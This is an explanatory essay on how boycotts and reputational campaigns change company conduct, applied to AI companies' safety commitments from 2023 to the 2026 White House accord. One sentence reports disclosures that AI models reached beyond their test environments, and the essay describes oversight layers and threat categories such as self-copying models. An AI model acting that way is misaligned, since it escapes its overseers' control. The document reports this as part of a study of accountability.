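# How public pressure changes company conduct, and how AI companies' safety promises are tracked

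## Campaigns against companies and the promises AI companies have made

Campaigners, journalists, employees and customers try to change what companies do by threatening their reputations, and at first they often win only a promise. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed a safety accord at a White House meeting about Americans' fears of artificial intelligence (AI). The accord set no penalties and no timeline, as Stan (2026) noted in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. On 3 December the same companies met officials again and accepted dates for some of the steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

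An announcement is not enough to show whether the companies will do anything differently by those dates, or whether they would have done it anyway. Campaigns against companies in older industries had the same problem, and the terms for it are easier to learn from campaigns against shoe companies than from those against software companies.

### The terms, as they apply to a shoe company

A reputational campaign is an organised effort to change a company's conduct by threatening its reputation. For example, a shoe company might own no factories and buy from suppliers abroad, one of which locks its fire doors during shifts and keeps people at work seventy hours a week. A campaign group could publish an account of that supplier and demand unlocked fire doors and a sixty-hour limit in every factory that makes the company's shoes. It could also picket shops, send its account to newspapers and ask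 universities that buy team kit from the company to buy elsewhere.

The group's campaign is also an example of private politics, the broader term for attempts to change a company's conduct by pressing the company directly rather than through law or government. Lobbying parliament for a factory-inspection act to get the same doors unlocked would not have been private politics. Private politics doesn't always work through reputation. A strike that stops the machines until managers unlock the doors also presses the company directly, but it works through lost output, which would hurt the company even if no newspaper reported the strike.

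Suppose the company responds by announcing that it has paid for a school near the factory. This is a prosocial claim, a statement that advertises a company's good works without addressing the campaign's complaint. The school may be real and worth having, but the factory doors are still locked. If the company instead accepts the sixty-hour limit but says nothing about the doors, it has made a concession, a public agreement to do some or all of what a campaign demands.

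A concession usually contains a commitment, which is a company's public promise to do or not do something in the future. For example, a company might promise that no supplier will schedule workers for more than sixty hours a week after the end of next year. Companies also make commitments without any campaign, such as when they volunteer a target to please investors. For someone tracking whether a company keeps its promise, the wording matters more than the origin, because a statement like "We take working hours seriously" can't be checked.

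A change of practice is a difference in what a company does, rather than in what it says, that an outsider could in principle observe. The outsider may need a factory visit, a payroll record or a worker who is willing to talk. A concession or a change of practice can happen without the other. The company might quietly drop its worst supplier and never admit that the campaign had anything to do with it, or it might publicly accept the limit and then fail to meet it by the deadline.

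One common failure is decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy on paper but leaves daily practice unchanged. For example, head office issues a code of conduct and appoints someone to oversee it, while the company's buyers keep placing rush orders that no factory could fill within a sixty-hour working week. This can happen without anyone lying. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn that an AI company's public commitment can likewise create the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing.

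### Who takes part

The campaign group picks the company and words the demand, but its power over a shoe company usually comes from the people it can reach. Customers can stop buying, though each buys only a pair or two. A business buyer, such as a department store or a university, can cancel a contract for thousands of pairs with one letter. Staff know what the company does beyond what it announces, and the company has to replace those who leave.

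Journalists publicize the complaint and also uncover things the company has not announced. According to Stan, reporters at Semafor and Politico learned from unnamed sources that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had come up with the idea for the September accord and circulated the draft. Anyone judging the accord would want to know that one of the companies it binds played a large part in writing it.

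Investors can put pressure on a company by selling their shares or voting against its directors. They may oppose safety commitments, although campaigners often count them as allies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that developing the most advanced AI costs so much that companies depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, neither of whom will tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. If that is right, a company may face pressure from campaigners to make a promise and from investors and suppliers to drop it.

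A watchdog is an organisation outside a company that records the company's commitments and reports whether they are kept. The Midas Project is one such watchdog for AI companies. Its Watchtower dashboard lists changes to their safety policies and what the project regards as violations of them, and Gallagher draws on its findings. A watchdog can also be a campaigner, which is a reason to check the evidence behind its verdicts.

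### The main promises

Four sets of promises matter most for what follows.

1. The White House commitments, 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers before release, to protect them from theft and to earn the public's trust.
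2. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Nine of the first sixteen signatories had also signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Inflection, IBM and Cohere. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, G42, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. All sixteen promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks.
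3. The companies' own safety frameworks, the earliest of which predate Seoul. A safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. By December 2025 twelve developers had one.
4. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, together with President Donald Trump. The companies promised internal controls on their models, and checks on those controls by an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board.

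Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed in 2023, were among the first sixteen signatories at Seoul in 2024, and signed again in 2026. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had gained more signatories by February 2025. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026, although Stan reports that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord.

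None of the four is plainly a concession. Governments brokered the promises of 2023 and 2024, the companies wrote the frameworks, and in 2026 an executive drafted the text and a president signed it. They are at the edge of private politics, because a government was often involved but no law was. They are still commitments, but an outsider has to judge them by the companies' own words rather than by a campaign's demand, as was possible with the shoe company.

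Wang and colleagues list the eight promises in the 2023 text: red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its dangers; sharing information about risks with governments and other companies; protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it; rewarding outsiders who report flaws; marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them; publishing what models can do and where they fail; researching risks to society; and working on society's greatest challenges. The promises were to hold until regulation covering the same issues came into force. President Joe Biden's successor later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

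Which models the promises covered depended on when a company signed. The July 2023 version covered only generative models more powerful than any then on the market, and listed OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of existing models. A company behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing models that the promises never covered. When a second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. That covers such a company's next advance, but not models weaker than what it already sells. The Associated Press noted in *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) that some of the promises called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

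The Seoul text, available in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is stricter about the worst cases. Under it, a company first sets the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. It then assesses how close its models are to that level, before release and, where appropriate, during training. It says in advance what protections it will use to keep the risk below that level. If no protections can do this, it does not develop or deploy the model. The signatories promised to publish frameworks along these lines before the next summit, in France.

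Three companies already had similar policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, an organisation that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, found that all three follow the same outline. Each describes the threats it covers, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or do AI research without people. Each commits the company to test whether a model is approaching a capability that could make such a catastrophe possible, and to tighten security as the model gets closer. The thresholds therefore mostly concern what a model can do, which a company can test, rather than how likely a disaster is, which is much harder to estimate.

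The Seoul text also lets companies change their approaches. The signatories said that these might evolve with the science, and that they would publish any changes and their reasons. They promised to be open about how they carry out the procedure, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. A company that weakens its framework and explains why can thus argue that it has kept its word. This matters in practice, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development from its own policy in February 2026. A more basic problem is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the twelve published frameworks.

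The 2026 accord asks for fewer thresholds and more supervision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of supervision. First, the company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological, chemical and other dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems found. The passage on break-ins followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their own models had reached beyond their test environments, and it appears to respond to them.

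Trump called the accord "morally binding". The dates came in December, and some commitments in the White House statement quoted by CNA are worded more weakly than others. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. A company whose committee first meets in March will have missed a target, but people could argue about whether it broke a promise.

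### Which promises now have law behind them

Legislators have taken up the safety framework more than anything else on the list:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts a similar duty on large developers.
- The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it.

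Such laws apply to few companies, as New York's definition of a large developer shows. The developer must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, have taken in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The act does not ordinarily cover a business that only buys an AI product. Illinois's law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. It adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

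Up to the end of November 2026, the federal government had tried to override state AI laws mainly through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The accord itself creates no legal duty, though its text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

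Legal backing has a limited effect because the company still writes the document that the law obliges it to follow. Gallagher gives the example of Anthropic, which published a separate, less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, so it would be a mistake to assume that a court would enforce it.

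This leaves two questions for people who run or judge campaigns. The first is when pressure changes a company's practice and not merely its statements. If the shoe company's suppliers unlock their doors in the year of the campaign, the reason may be the campaign or a new fire code that opened doors nationwide. Finding out requires a comparison group of similar companies or plants that nobody targeted, which shows roughly what would have happened without the campaign. The second question is how an outsider can know that practice has changed at all when the company holds most of the evidence and the promise is loosely worded. One approach is to break a broad commitment into indicators, which are narrow questions that evidence can answer. Wang and colleagues made thirty indicators from the eight promises of 2023. For the shoe company, one might be whether the fire doors open from the inside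 during the night shift.

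## Why a threat to its reputation moves a company to talk or to change

A campaign group usually has less money than the company it attacks, no seat on its board and no authority over its managers. Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, asks in *Reputation, risk, and anti-corporate activism* (2016) why managers would ever concede to activists, who are outnumbered by ordinary customers and investors and whose aims often look radical from inside the company. He and his co-authors produced much of the evidence on this question. Their studies draw on overlapping sets of newspapers and years, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

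He answers that the group only has to make managers expect damage from other people.

### From an accusation to a response

The process starts with an accusation that clashes with the image a company has built. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, called a boycott of StarKist tuna because its owner, Heinz, was killing dolphins with its fishing equipment. According to *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), the group's director did not claim the boycott would reduce Heinz's revenue. The plan relied on the contrast between the dead dolphins and the caring, health-conscious image Heinz wanted. By the same logic, an accusation of locking fire doors would probably hurt a shoe company that advertises its concern for workers more than one that advertises only low prices.

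Few people read a campaign group's own reports, so campaigners need newspapers or broadcasters to report their accusations. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, separates two ways a boycott can disrupt a company. Market disruption interferes with the company's finances, and King measures it by the fall in the share price. Mediated disruption works through a third party, usually the press, that links the company's name to the problem. Coverage also shows readers that somebody other than the campaigners thought the complaint worth reporting.

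The people the company depends on now have a reason to doubt it, which McDonnell and King call an image threat. There is only weak evidence that customers, the most obvious of these people, act on their doubts. King says in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* (2019) that he and his colleagues looked at purchasing data and found that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought no differently from people who did not support it. Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* describes a large study of shoppers with a similar result. In many places new customers made up for those who stayed away, and even where shoppers were more socially conscious, spending was only about 3 per cent lower than elsewhere.

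One exception is SoulCycle, a chain of fitness classes, which lost business in 2019 after news broke that the chair of its parent company would host a fundraiser for Donald Trump. King thinks members stayed away because they exercise in front of their friends, who would notice if they turned up. People probably feel less of this pressure over a subscription they use alone, such as the ChatGPT accounts that campaigners have asked users to cancel.

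The reactions of staff and job applicants may matter more to a company than those of shoppers. King told Kellogg Insight that a media spectacle can damage a company's internal culture and its recruitment. He also said that public authorities are less lenient towards a company whose reputation is already damaged. Politicians may also avoid being associated with such a company. *Blacklisted Benefactors*, a study of boycotts and corporate campaign contributions, found that politicians returned a larger share of a company's contributions after a boycott.

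The effect on investors is easier to measure. In *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, King and Soule (2007) studied 342 protests against companies that the *New York Times* covered. According to BYU News' *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines*, they found that the target's share price fell by 0.1 per cent for every paragraph the newspaper printed, and that the number of protesters made no difference. In a separate analysis of 133 boycotts and 177 companies, summarised by the Kellogg School of Management, King found that share prices fell by an average of 0.5 per cent after the announcement and, if the boycott continued, by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage.

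For a company worth $10 billion, a fall of half a per cent is $50 million, although a fall that small can't be distinguished from the ordinary movement of one company's shares. The figure per paragraph may also overstate the effect of an article's length. Editors give more space to worse scandals, so some of the fall may be a response to what the company did. Other studies of boycotts have found no fall in the share price, or even a rise.

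Managers can act before any of these people do. They only need a rough estimate of the expected loss, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its chance. If a university that buys $2 million of kit has a one-in-five chance of going elsewhere, the shoe company's expected loss is $400,000, so paying $300,000 to remove the risk would be worthwhile. A company can therefore respond to a boycott even when hardly anyone joins it.

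Managers respond in different ways. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, as the coalition demanded, and also announced a 35 per cent increase in its spending with minority-owned businesses. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television shows full of sex and violence. Two months later, Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional American values on television. King cites Toyota's response as a concession and Burger King's as an attempt to protect the company's image.

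### How often boycotts win a concession

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) tested this account on corporate boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) reports that about 25 per cent of those boycotts won a concession, as did 22.4 per cent of 210 boycotts in its own sample.

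King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a great deal of media attention, and that coverage had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had already fallen. King also linked earlier declines in sales to boycott success, but linked the larger effect of coverage to the earlier fall in reputation. One explanation is that a company with a damaged reputation has less goodwill left to absorb another scandal. Another is that its managers were already looking for something to fix, so the boycott may have determined what they fixed rather than whether they fixed anything.

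In a 2011 study, King found that formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements all attracted more press coverage, but none of them affected the initial fall in the share price. That fall depended more on the company. Large companies were vulnerable to both coverage and a fall, while companies with spare resources were better able to avoid a fall. A high reputation protected a company's shares at first but drew more press attention, and continuing attention was followed by further falls.

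The 25 per cent figure probably overstates the chance that a boycott will work. It covers only boycotts reported in a national newspaper, and the rest presumably did worse. It also counts concessions that companies announced, whether or not they carried them out, and some companies might have made the same change without a boycott. The link between press coverage and concessions may not be causal either, because a boycott with a strong case may win both.

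The figures are also old. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) counts 213 boycotts in the six largest US newspapers between 1990 and 2007. By contrast, #GrabYourWallet, a campaign against companies connected with Trump, called for boycotts of more than fifty companies in about two hundred days. King has wondered whether so many campaigns dilute one another. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, he has suggested that a company might now do better to "wait it out". If attention is what makes companies respond, a campaign today may have to compete harder for it than the boycotts in his sample did.

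### What companies publish after a boycott

About three quarters of the boycotts in these samples ended without a concession, but a company can respond to a boycott without conceding. McDonnell and King studied what boycotted companies told the public. They used six national newspapers to identify 195 boycotts of publicly traded companies, again from 1990 to 2005. Some boycotts targeted several companies, so they counted each pairing of a boycott and a company as a separate case, which gave them 221 cases.

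For each boycott, McDonnell and King searched two press-release services for the company's prosocial claims in the six months before the boycott was announced and the six months after. These claims were press releases about activities such as disaster relief, support for schools and the arts, and environmental programmes. The researchers excluded awards and anything else whose timing the company did not control, leaving 1,283 claims. The average company made 2.42 claims before the announcement and 3.37 after it. Its other press releases did not increase, so it wasn't just publishing more of everything.

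To check whether companies in general were making more prosocial claims in those months, McDonnell and King built a comparison group. For each boycotted company, they drew three from the 500 largest on the stock market, all in the same tier of *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies, and kept the one whose earlier number of prosocial claims was closest. The number of claims in this group fell slightly. After adjustment for that fall and for the volume of other releases, the study's coefficients imply that boycotted companies made roughly 55 per cent more claims than they otherwise would have.

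McDonnell and King deliberately chose most of the comparison companies from other industries, because a scandal at one shoe company may lead its rivals to advertise their virtues too. With that choice, they couldn't rule out that something in the boycotted industries caused the increase, so they also compared each of fifty boycotted companies with its rival closest in size. The results were similar.

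Companies put out more releases after a boycott, but none of those releases mentioned it. They were no longer than the earlier ones and no more likely to announce a donation or a partner, and the donations were no larger.

The increase was not the same everywhere:

- **Press coverage.** Each further newspaper article about the boycott raised the rate of prosocial claims by about 12 per cent.
- **Habit.** Companies that had made more claims before the boycott made more after it. Among companies that had made three, those with heavy coverage were more than twice as likely to issue at least four afterwards as those with light coverage. Among companies that had made none, coverage made little difference.
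- **Reputation.** Highly ranked companies generally responded with more claims, unless they had already made a great many. McDonnell and King suggest that managers of those companies felt protected by their earlier efforts.

Companies that had made more claims before a boycott were much more likely to make several afterwards. A company outside *Fortune*'s ranking that had made no earlier claims had less than a 1 per cent chance of making at least four after the boycott. With ten earlier claims, the chance was nearly 70 per cent. For a highly ranked company, the chance rose from 8 per cent to a little over 50 per cent. A company with a department that writes such releases can presumably write more of them at short notice.

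The result for reputation is less secure. McDonnell and King report a 30 per cent gap between the top and middle tiers, but the coefficient in their table implies a gap of about 9 per cent between one tier and the next, and 30 per cent only between the top tier and companies outside the ranking. The coefficient is only 1.6 times its standard error, which is weak evidence by the usual conventions. It is larger in the versions of the analysis that account for the protective effect of earlier claims.

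This is the best evidence that pressure can make a company communicate more without changing its conduct, but it doesn't quite prove it. McDonnell and King counted press releases and did not check whether the companies had changed their practices, so some of those that issued more good news may also have fixed the problem. Still, most boycotts of the period won no concession, and the average boycotted company issued more good news about itself anyway. A campaign group that sees a burst of good news from its target can infer little more than that the managers have noticed the campaign.

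### Whether defensive measures make a company more open later

A company under repeated attack may go beyond press releases. Nike spent years rejecting complaints about sweatshops, saying it did not own the factories. After protests at more than forty universities with Nike contracts, the company adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and audited the factories over six hundred times in the next five years. In 2001 it began publishing an annual responsibility report and set up a board committee on the subject. McDonnell and colleagues ask whether such reports and committees, which a company may adopt mainly to defend itself, make it more open to the next group of activists.

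From 1993 to 2009, they followed 300 large US companies chosen at random from those that existed before 1990 and had been in the *Fortune* 500 during the study period. For each year they counted boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues. Anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could submit a proposal for a vote at the annual meeting. Such proposals almost never pass, and those that do rarely bind the directors, so they put pressure on a company mainly by embarrassing it, as boycotts do.

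Companies that faced more of these challenges were more likely to adopt a report or a committee in the following year. In the study's estimates, each extra challenge was associated with about 16 per cent higher odds of adopting a report and 26 per cent higher odds of adopting a committee, although the estimate for reports is less certain. Few companies were simply doing as activists asked. The researchers found 194 proposals that requested a report or a fuller one, but only three cases in which a company issued its first report the year after such a request.

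McDonnell and colleagues then measured each company's openness by how it responded to shareholder proposals. A company can agree to a proposal, let it go to a vote, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, for permission to leave it out. Among proposals about environmental risk, Gillette agreed to one in 2003, General Electric let one go to a vote in 1998 although the rules would have allowed it to object, and Mead Corporation got permission to leave one out in 2001. The researchers scored each company from −1, for trying to leave out every proposal, to 1, for agreeing to every one.

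They then paired each of 121 adoptions of a report or committee with a company that had seemed about as likely to adopt one that year but had not. From the year before adoption to the year after, the adopters' openness scores improved by 0.23 relative to the others'. More than half of that gap arose because the other companies' scores fell by about 0.15. The adopters' scores rose by less than 0.1. The gap remained four years after adoption.

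If this is right, a measure a company adopts for show can have effects its managers didn't plan. Someone has to gather the facts for a report, and outsiders can then use them. Directors on a responsibility committee know that people may blame them for the next scandal. Decoupling may therefore be less stable than it looks, because people appointed for show may start to do the job.

However, a company can agree to a shareholder proposal without changing its conduct. McDonnell and colleagues also checked whether adopters' ratings for social responsibility rose, and found no significant increase. They ran this check to rule out that the companies had become more open because they had become more responsible in general. The result is disappointing for campaigners, because the companies became more open without visibly improving their conduct. It isn't conclusive either way, because the researchers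 had to estimate the missing ratings for about 27 per cent of the company-years.

### A small model of the choice

A simple model, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates when a company would talk and when it would change. Suppose the shoe company can respond to the campaign in three ways, with costs in millions of dollars.

- It can refuse openly and suffer the full damage of the campaign, L = 10.
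- It can make the change, which costs c = 4 and ends the campaign.
- It can talk, which means announcing something and leaving its practice alone. The announcement costs t = 0.5. There is a chance d that someone exposes it, in which case the company suffers L and a further penalty for hypocrisy, x = 5.

The expected cost of talk is therefore t + d(L + x), or 0.5 + 15d. The company picks whichever response costs least. Change beats talk when c < t + d(L + x), which rearranges to

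d > (c − t) / (L + x) = 3.5 / 15 ≈ 0.23.

The company unlocks the doors only if outsiders have more than about a one-in-four chance of discovering that they are still locked; otherwise it talks about the problem while leaving them locked.

Now suppose the change costs 12 instead of 4. The company never makes it, however good the monitoring, because refusing costs only 10. It talks as long as the cost of talking, 0.5 + 15d, is below 10, and refuses openly once d passes about 0.63.

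| Chance of exposure (d) | Cost of talk | Choice if change costs 4 | Choice if change costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Talk | Talk |
| 0.3 | 5 | Change | Talk |
| 0.5 | 8 | Change | Talk |
| 0.7 | 11 | Change | Refuse |

Better monitoring changes a company's conduct only when changing would hurt the company less than the campaign does. Otherwise, the company eventually stops making empty promises and openly refuses. That has some value because people learn where the company stands, but the workers are no better off. Anthropic's open withdrawal of its pledge to pause development might be such a refusal, though a company can drop a promise for other reasons.

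The model is also consistent with the finding that heavy coverage brings both more concessions and more press releases. If change costs 4 and the chance of exposure is 0.1, the company ignores a campaign that would do less than about 1.1 in damage, only talks when the damage would be between 1.1 and 30, and changes when it would be higher. With a 0.3 chance of exposure, the range in which it only talks narrows to between about 2.9 and 6.7. A growing campaign therefore moves some companies from silence to talk and others from talk to change, depending on how closely outsiders are watching. This isn't a test of the model, because the model came after the findings.

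One of its doubtful assumptions is that people believe the company when it really does change. If there is a one-in-five chance that they don't, and the company suffers the full damage anyway, the expected loss from changing is 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, and changing is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is above 0.37. Monitors who can confirm good conduct are therefore useful, as well as those who catch bad conduct.

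The model also treats the damage from refusing as fixed. If managers think the story will fade within two weeks, they may put L at 3, and then even a change that costs 4 isn't worth making. The hypocrisy penalty is a guess too. It suits a broken promise about fire doors better than an advertisement for a school, which stays true even if the doors turn out to be locked. Without the penalty, the company with the cheap change would not make it until d reached 0.35, and the one with the expensive change would keep talking until d reached 0.95.

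Finally, in the model the company chooses once and makes the whole change or none of it. The study of reports and committees suggests this is too simple, since a report that a company publishes as talk gives outsiders information and may raise the chance of exposure next time. Campaigners can also split a demand. The sixty-hour limit might cost the shoe company 12, because it would have to order earlier and pay more, while unlocking the doors might cost 1. If the same campaign demanded only unlocked doors, the company would unlock them once the chance of exposure passed about 3 per cent.

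## Choosing the company and the demand

A campaign group rarely has the money to press a whole industry at once. According to *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005), the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, had an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million and expected a campaign to cost $1 million a year for three to five years. A poor choice of company or demand could tie up much of its budget for years.

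### Which company to press

Campaigners often target a better-known company, or one with a better reputation, instead of the one that does the most harm. Soule (2021) names three grounds for choosing a target: visibility, hypocrisy and receptivity. When RAN wanted an American carmaker to do more about climate change, it chose Ford, which met all three, although General Motors had shown greater opposition to climate measures. Ford had one prominent brand in the United States, while General Motors spread its reputation over nine. Ford had promised to raise the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 per cent by 2005, then announced that it would miss the goal. Its chairman, Bill Ford, had supported environmental causes. Ford also had the worst fleet fuel economy of the American carmakers.

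Baron and Diermeier's model explains why such a company is attractive. They treat a campaign as an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward if the company meets it, and harm if the company refuses. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a believable promise to leave the company alone. The company concedes if

cost of meeting the demand ≤ reward + harm avoided.

Suppose the shoe company expects a campaign to do $6 million of damage and values the group's praise at $1 million. It will then accept any demand that costs up to $7 million. In the model, the group knows this and makes a demand that costs the full $7 million, which leaves the company $6 million worse off whether it concedes or refuses. Baron and Diermeier therefore compare a campaign to extortion.

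Some companies refuse on principle, whatever the threat. Let p be the chance that the target is not one of them. The group has to pay for the harm only if the company refuses, so on average a threat costs it less against a company that is likely to give in. In the simplest version of the model, the best threat is

h = pγ / (2ηβ(1 − p)),

where γ is the value the group places on each unit of change, η is what that unit costs the company, and β measures how expensive the company is to hurt. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, p/(1 − p) rises from 1 to 4, so the group threatens four times as much harm. If it has no reward to offer, it also demands four times as much change. A company with a name for giving in can therefore expect harsher campaigns as well as more of them.

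The same reasoning can lead a group to press a company's customers instead of the company itself. Few shoppers knew the timber company Boise Cascade, so RAN went to the copy-shop chain Kinko's and the home-improvement retailers Home Depot and Lowe's, which sold or used the kind of wood it produced. Lowe's agreed before RAN had run a single advertisement against it. Boise Cascade, facing the loss of part of its market, then agreed to stop logging old-growth forests. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* presents a separate model, in which a group chooses between companies in different industries. The group is likely to press the company that has the weaker reputation or the one that cares more about its reputation. The second result would explain why groups go after a well-known retailer instead of the supplier that does the harm.

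### What happens to companies with good reputations

In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) found that a company was more likely to face a boycott if it had a better reputation, and also if it had announced more good works in the previous six months. This is the opposite of the protection from campaigns that companies sometimes hope good works will bring. King and McDonnell suggest that a virtuous image raises expectations, so bad conduct stands out more, and that activists also choose admired companies to get attention for their cause.

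Sharon Gilad, who reviewed an early version of the study for Jotwell, an online journal, was not surprised by the result for reputation, since reputation largely reflects commercial success and activists want visible targets. She found the result for good works more troubling, unless companies' announcements are a poor guide to their behavior and activists can tell. The study measured announcements, so it can't show that activists target companies that behave better.

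McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) followed activists' dealings with 300 large companies over fifteen years. In *Taking Aim*, they argue that activists target the most receptive and the most resistant companies and leave those in between alone.

A company that attracts campaigns won't necessarily give in to them. In *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, Dixon and colleagues (2016) studied the outcomes of campaigns by activist organisations in the 1990s and early 2000s. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that lead to a result, rather than estimating the effect of each condition separately. Far-reaching protest helped campaigners when the target was highly visible and when the state supported their cause or the media scrutinised the company heavily. The researchers found several combinations that led to success and several that led to outcomes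 more favourable to the company.

This gives a group choosing between two shoe companies a reason to ask which one a labour inspector or a newspaper is already investigating, as well as which is more famous. It is weaker evidence that visibility causes success, because campaigners choose companies they expect to beat. Baron and Diermeier warn that studies of campaign success have to allow for that.

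### Whether this punishes companies for making promises

If campaigners always press the company that has promised most, its rivals may learn to promise less. Balsiger (2014), in *Managing Protest*, observes that ignoring activists often benefits a company, because activists concentrate on big companies and on those that show some willingness, and can then hold managers to their own declarations. Gilad likewise worries that irresponsible companies come under little pressure to improve. An AI company with a long, specific safety framework gives its critics more to check than one with two pages of principles.

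The model supports the objection in two ways. A company that improves before anyone asks gains nothing if the group takes the improvement as the new starting point and demands more. A company willing to change also has a reason to hide its willingness by fighting lawsuits and shareholder proposals, so that activists think it is a hard target.

Holding a company to its promise is different from demanding more because it made one. The company chose the promise and probably gained some trust by making it. If nobody checks, a careless company can make the same promise without keeping it, and the company that keeps its word gets no advantage. Raising the demand after each concession is harder to defend and is also poor tactics. In the model, a company that expects this will fight from the start, whereas one that is willing to change will concede at once if the group is known for keeping its side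 of a bargain.

Such a group can sometimes avoid a campaign. Campaigns cost money and may fail, so in the simple version of the model, a group facing a company with p = 0.8 does just as well without campaigning if the company volunteers 40 per cent of the change a campaign would demand.

The answer also depends on what the group does next. RAN asked each new target in an industry to do more than the last, so the first company to concede could gain an advantage. After Citigroup gave in to RAN's campaign over the financing of environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive offered to call the next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to make similar changes. RAN accepted. Citigroup had held out for three years, but Bank of America conceded immediately and JP Morgan Chase after a year.

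Companies may also improve to avoid being next. In the model, if a group can press only one of two similar companies, each makes changes in the hope that the group will choose the other. Baron and Diermeier claim that each then changes more than a campaign would have required. Their own formulas imply that each changes somewhat less than that, though if the threatened harm is larger than the reward, the two together change more than a single target would. None of this happens if the group stops after its first win. In that case the objection is right, and the responsive company has had to change because it was open to changing, while its rivals have not.

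### One company or the whole industry

Suppose the sixty-hour limit would cost the shoe company $4 million a year, and a rival without a limit could use its lower costs to take another $7 million of the company's profit. Conceding alone would cost the company $11 million, so it would refuse if the campaign could do only $10 million of damage. If the limit bound the rival too, conceding would cost about $4 million and the company might agree. Baron and Diermeier include this competitive loss in the cost of conceding, and conclude that a group has to demand less when the company faces such a loss. The loss matters less if the company expects campaigns to target its rivals soon.

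A company also finds it harder to keep meeting a demand that puts it at a disadvantage to its competitors. The disadvantage continues every year, while the threat that made the company agree fades as journalists and campaigners move on. Anthropic, for example, cited competitive pressure when it dropped its pledge to pause development. Balsiger's *Explaining Dynamic Strategies for Defending Company Legitimacy* describes how some companies in France and Switzerland made early concessions to campaigns against sweatshops and later withdrew them. Balsiger attributes these reversals to a contest over legitimacy, so they don't show that competition was the cause.

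If a campaign gets one company to end seventy-hour weeks, that company's customers may move to a rival that still runs them, and some of the overwork will move too. Similarly, an AI company that delays a model for testing may lose users to one that doesn't test.

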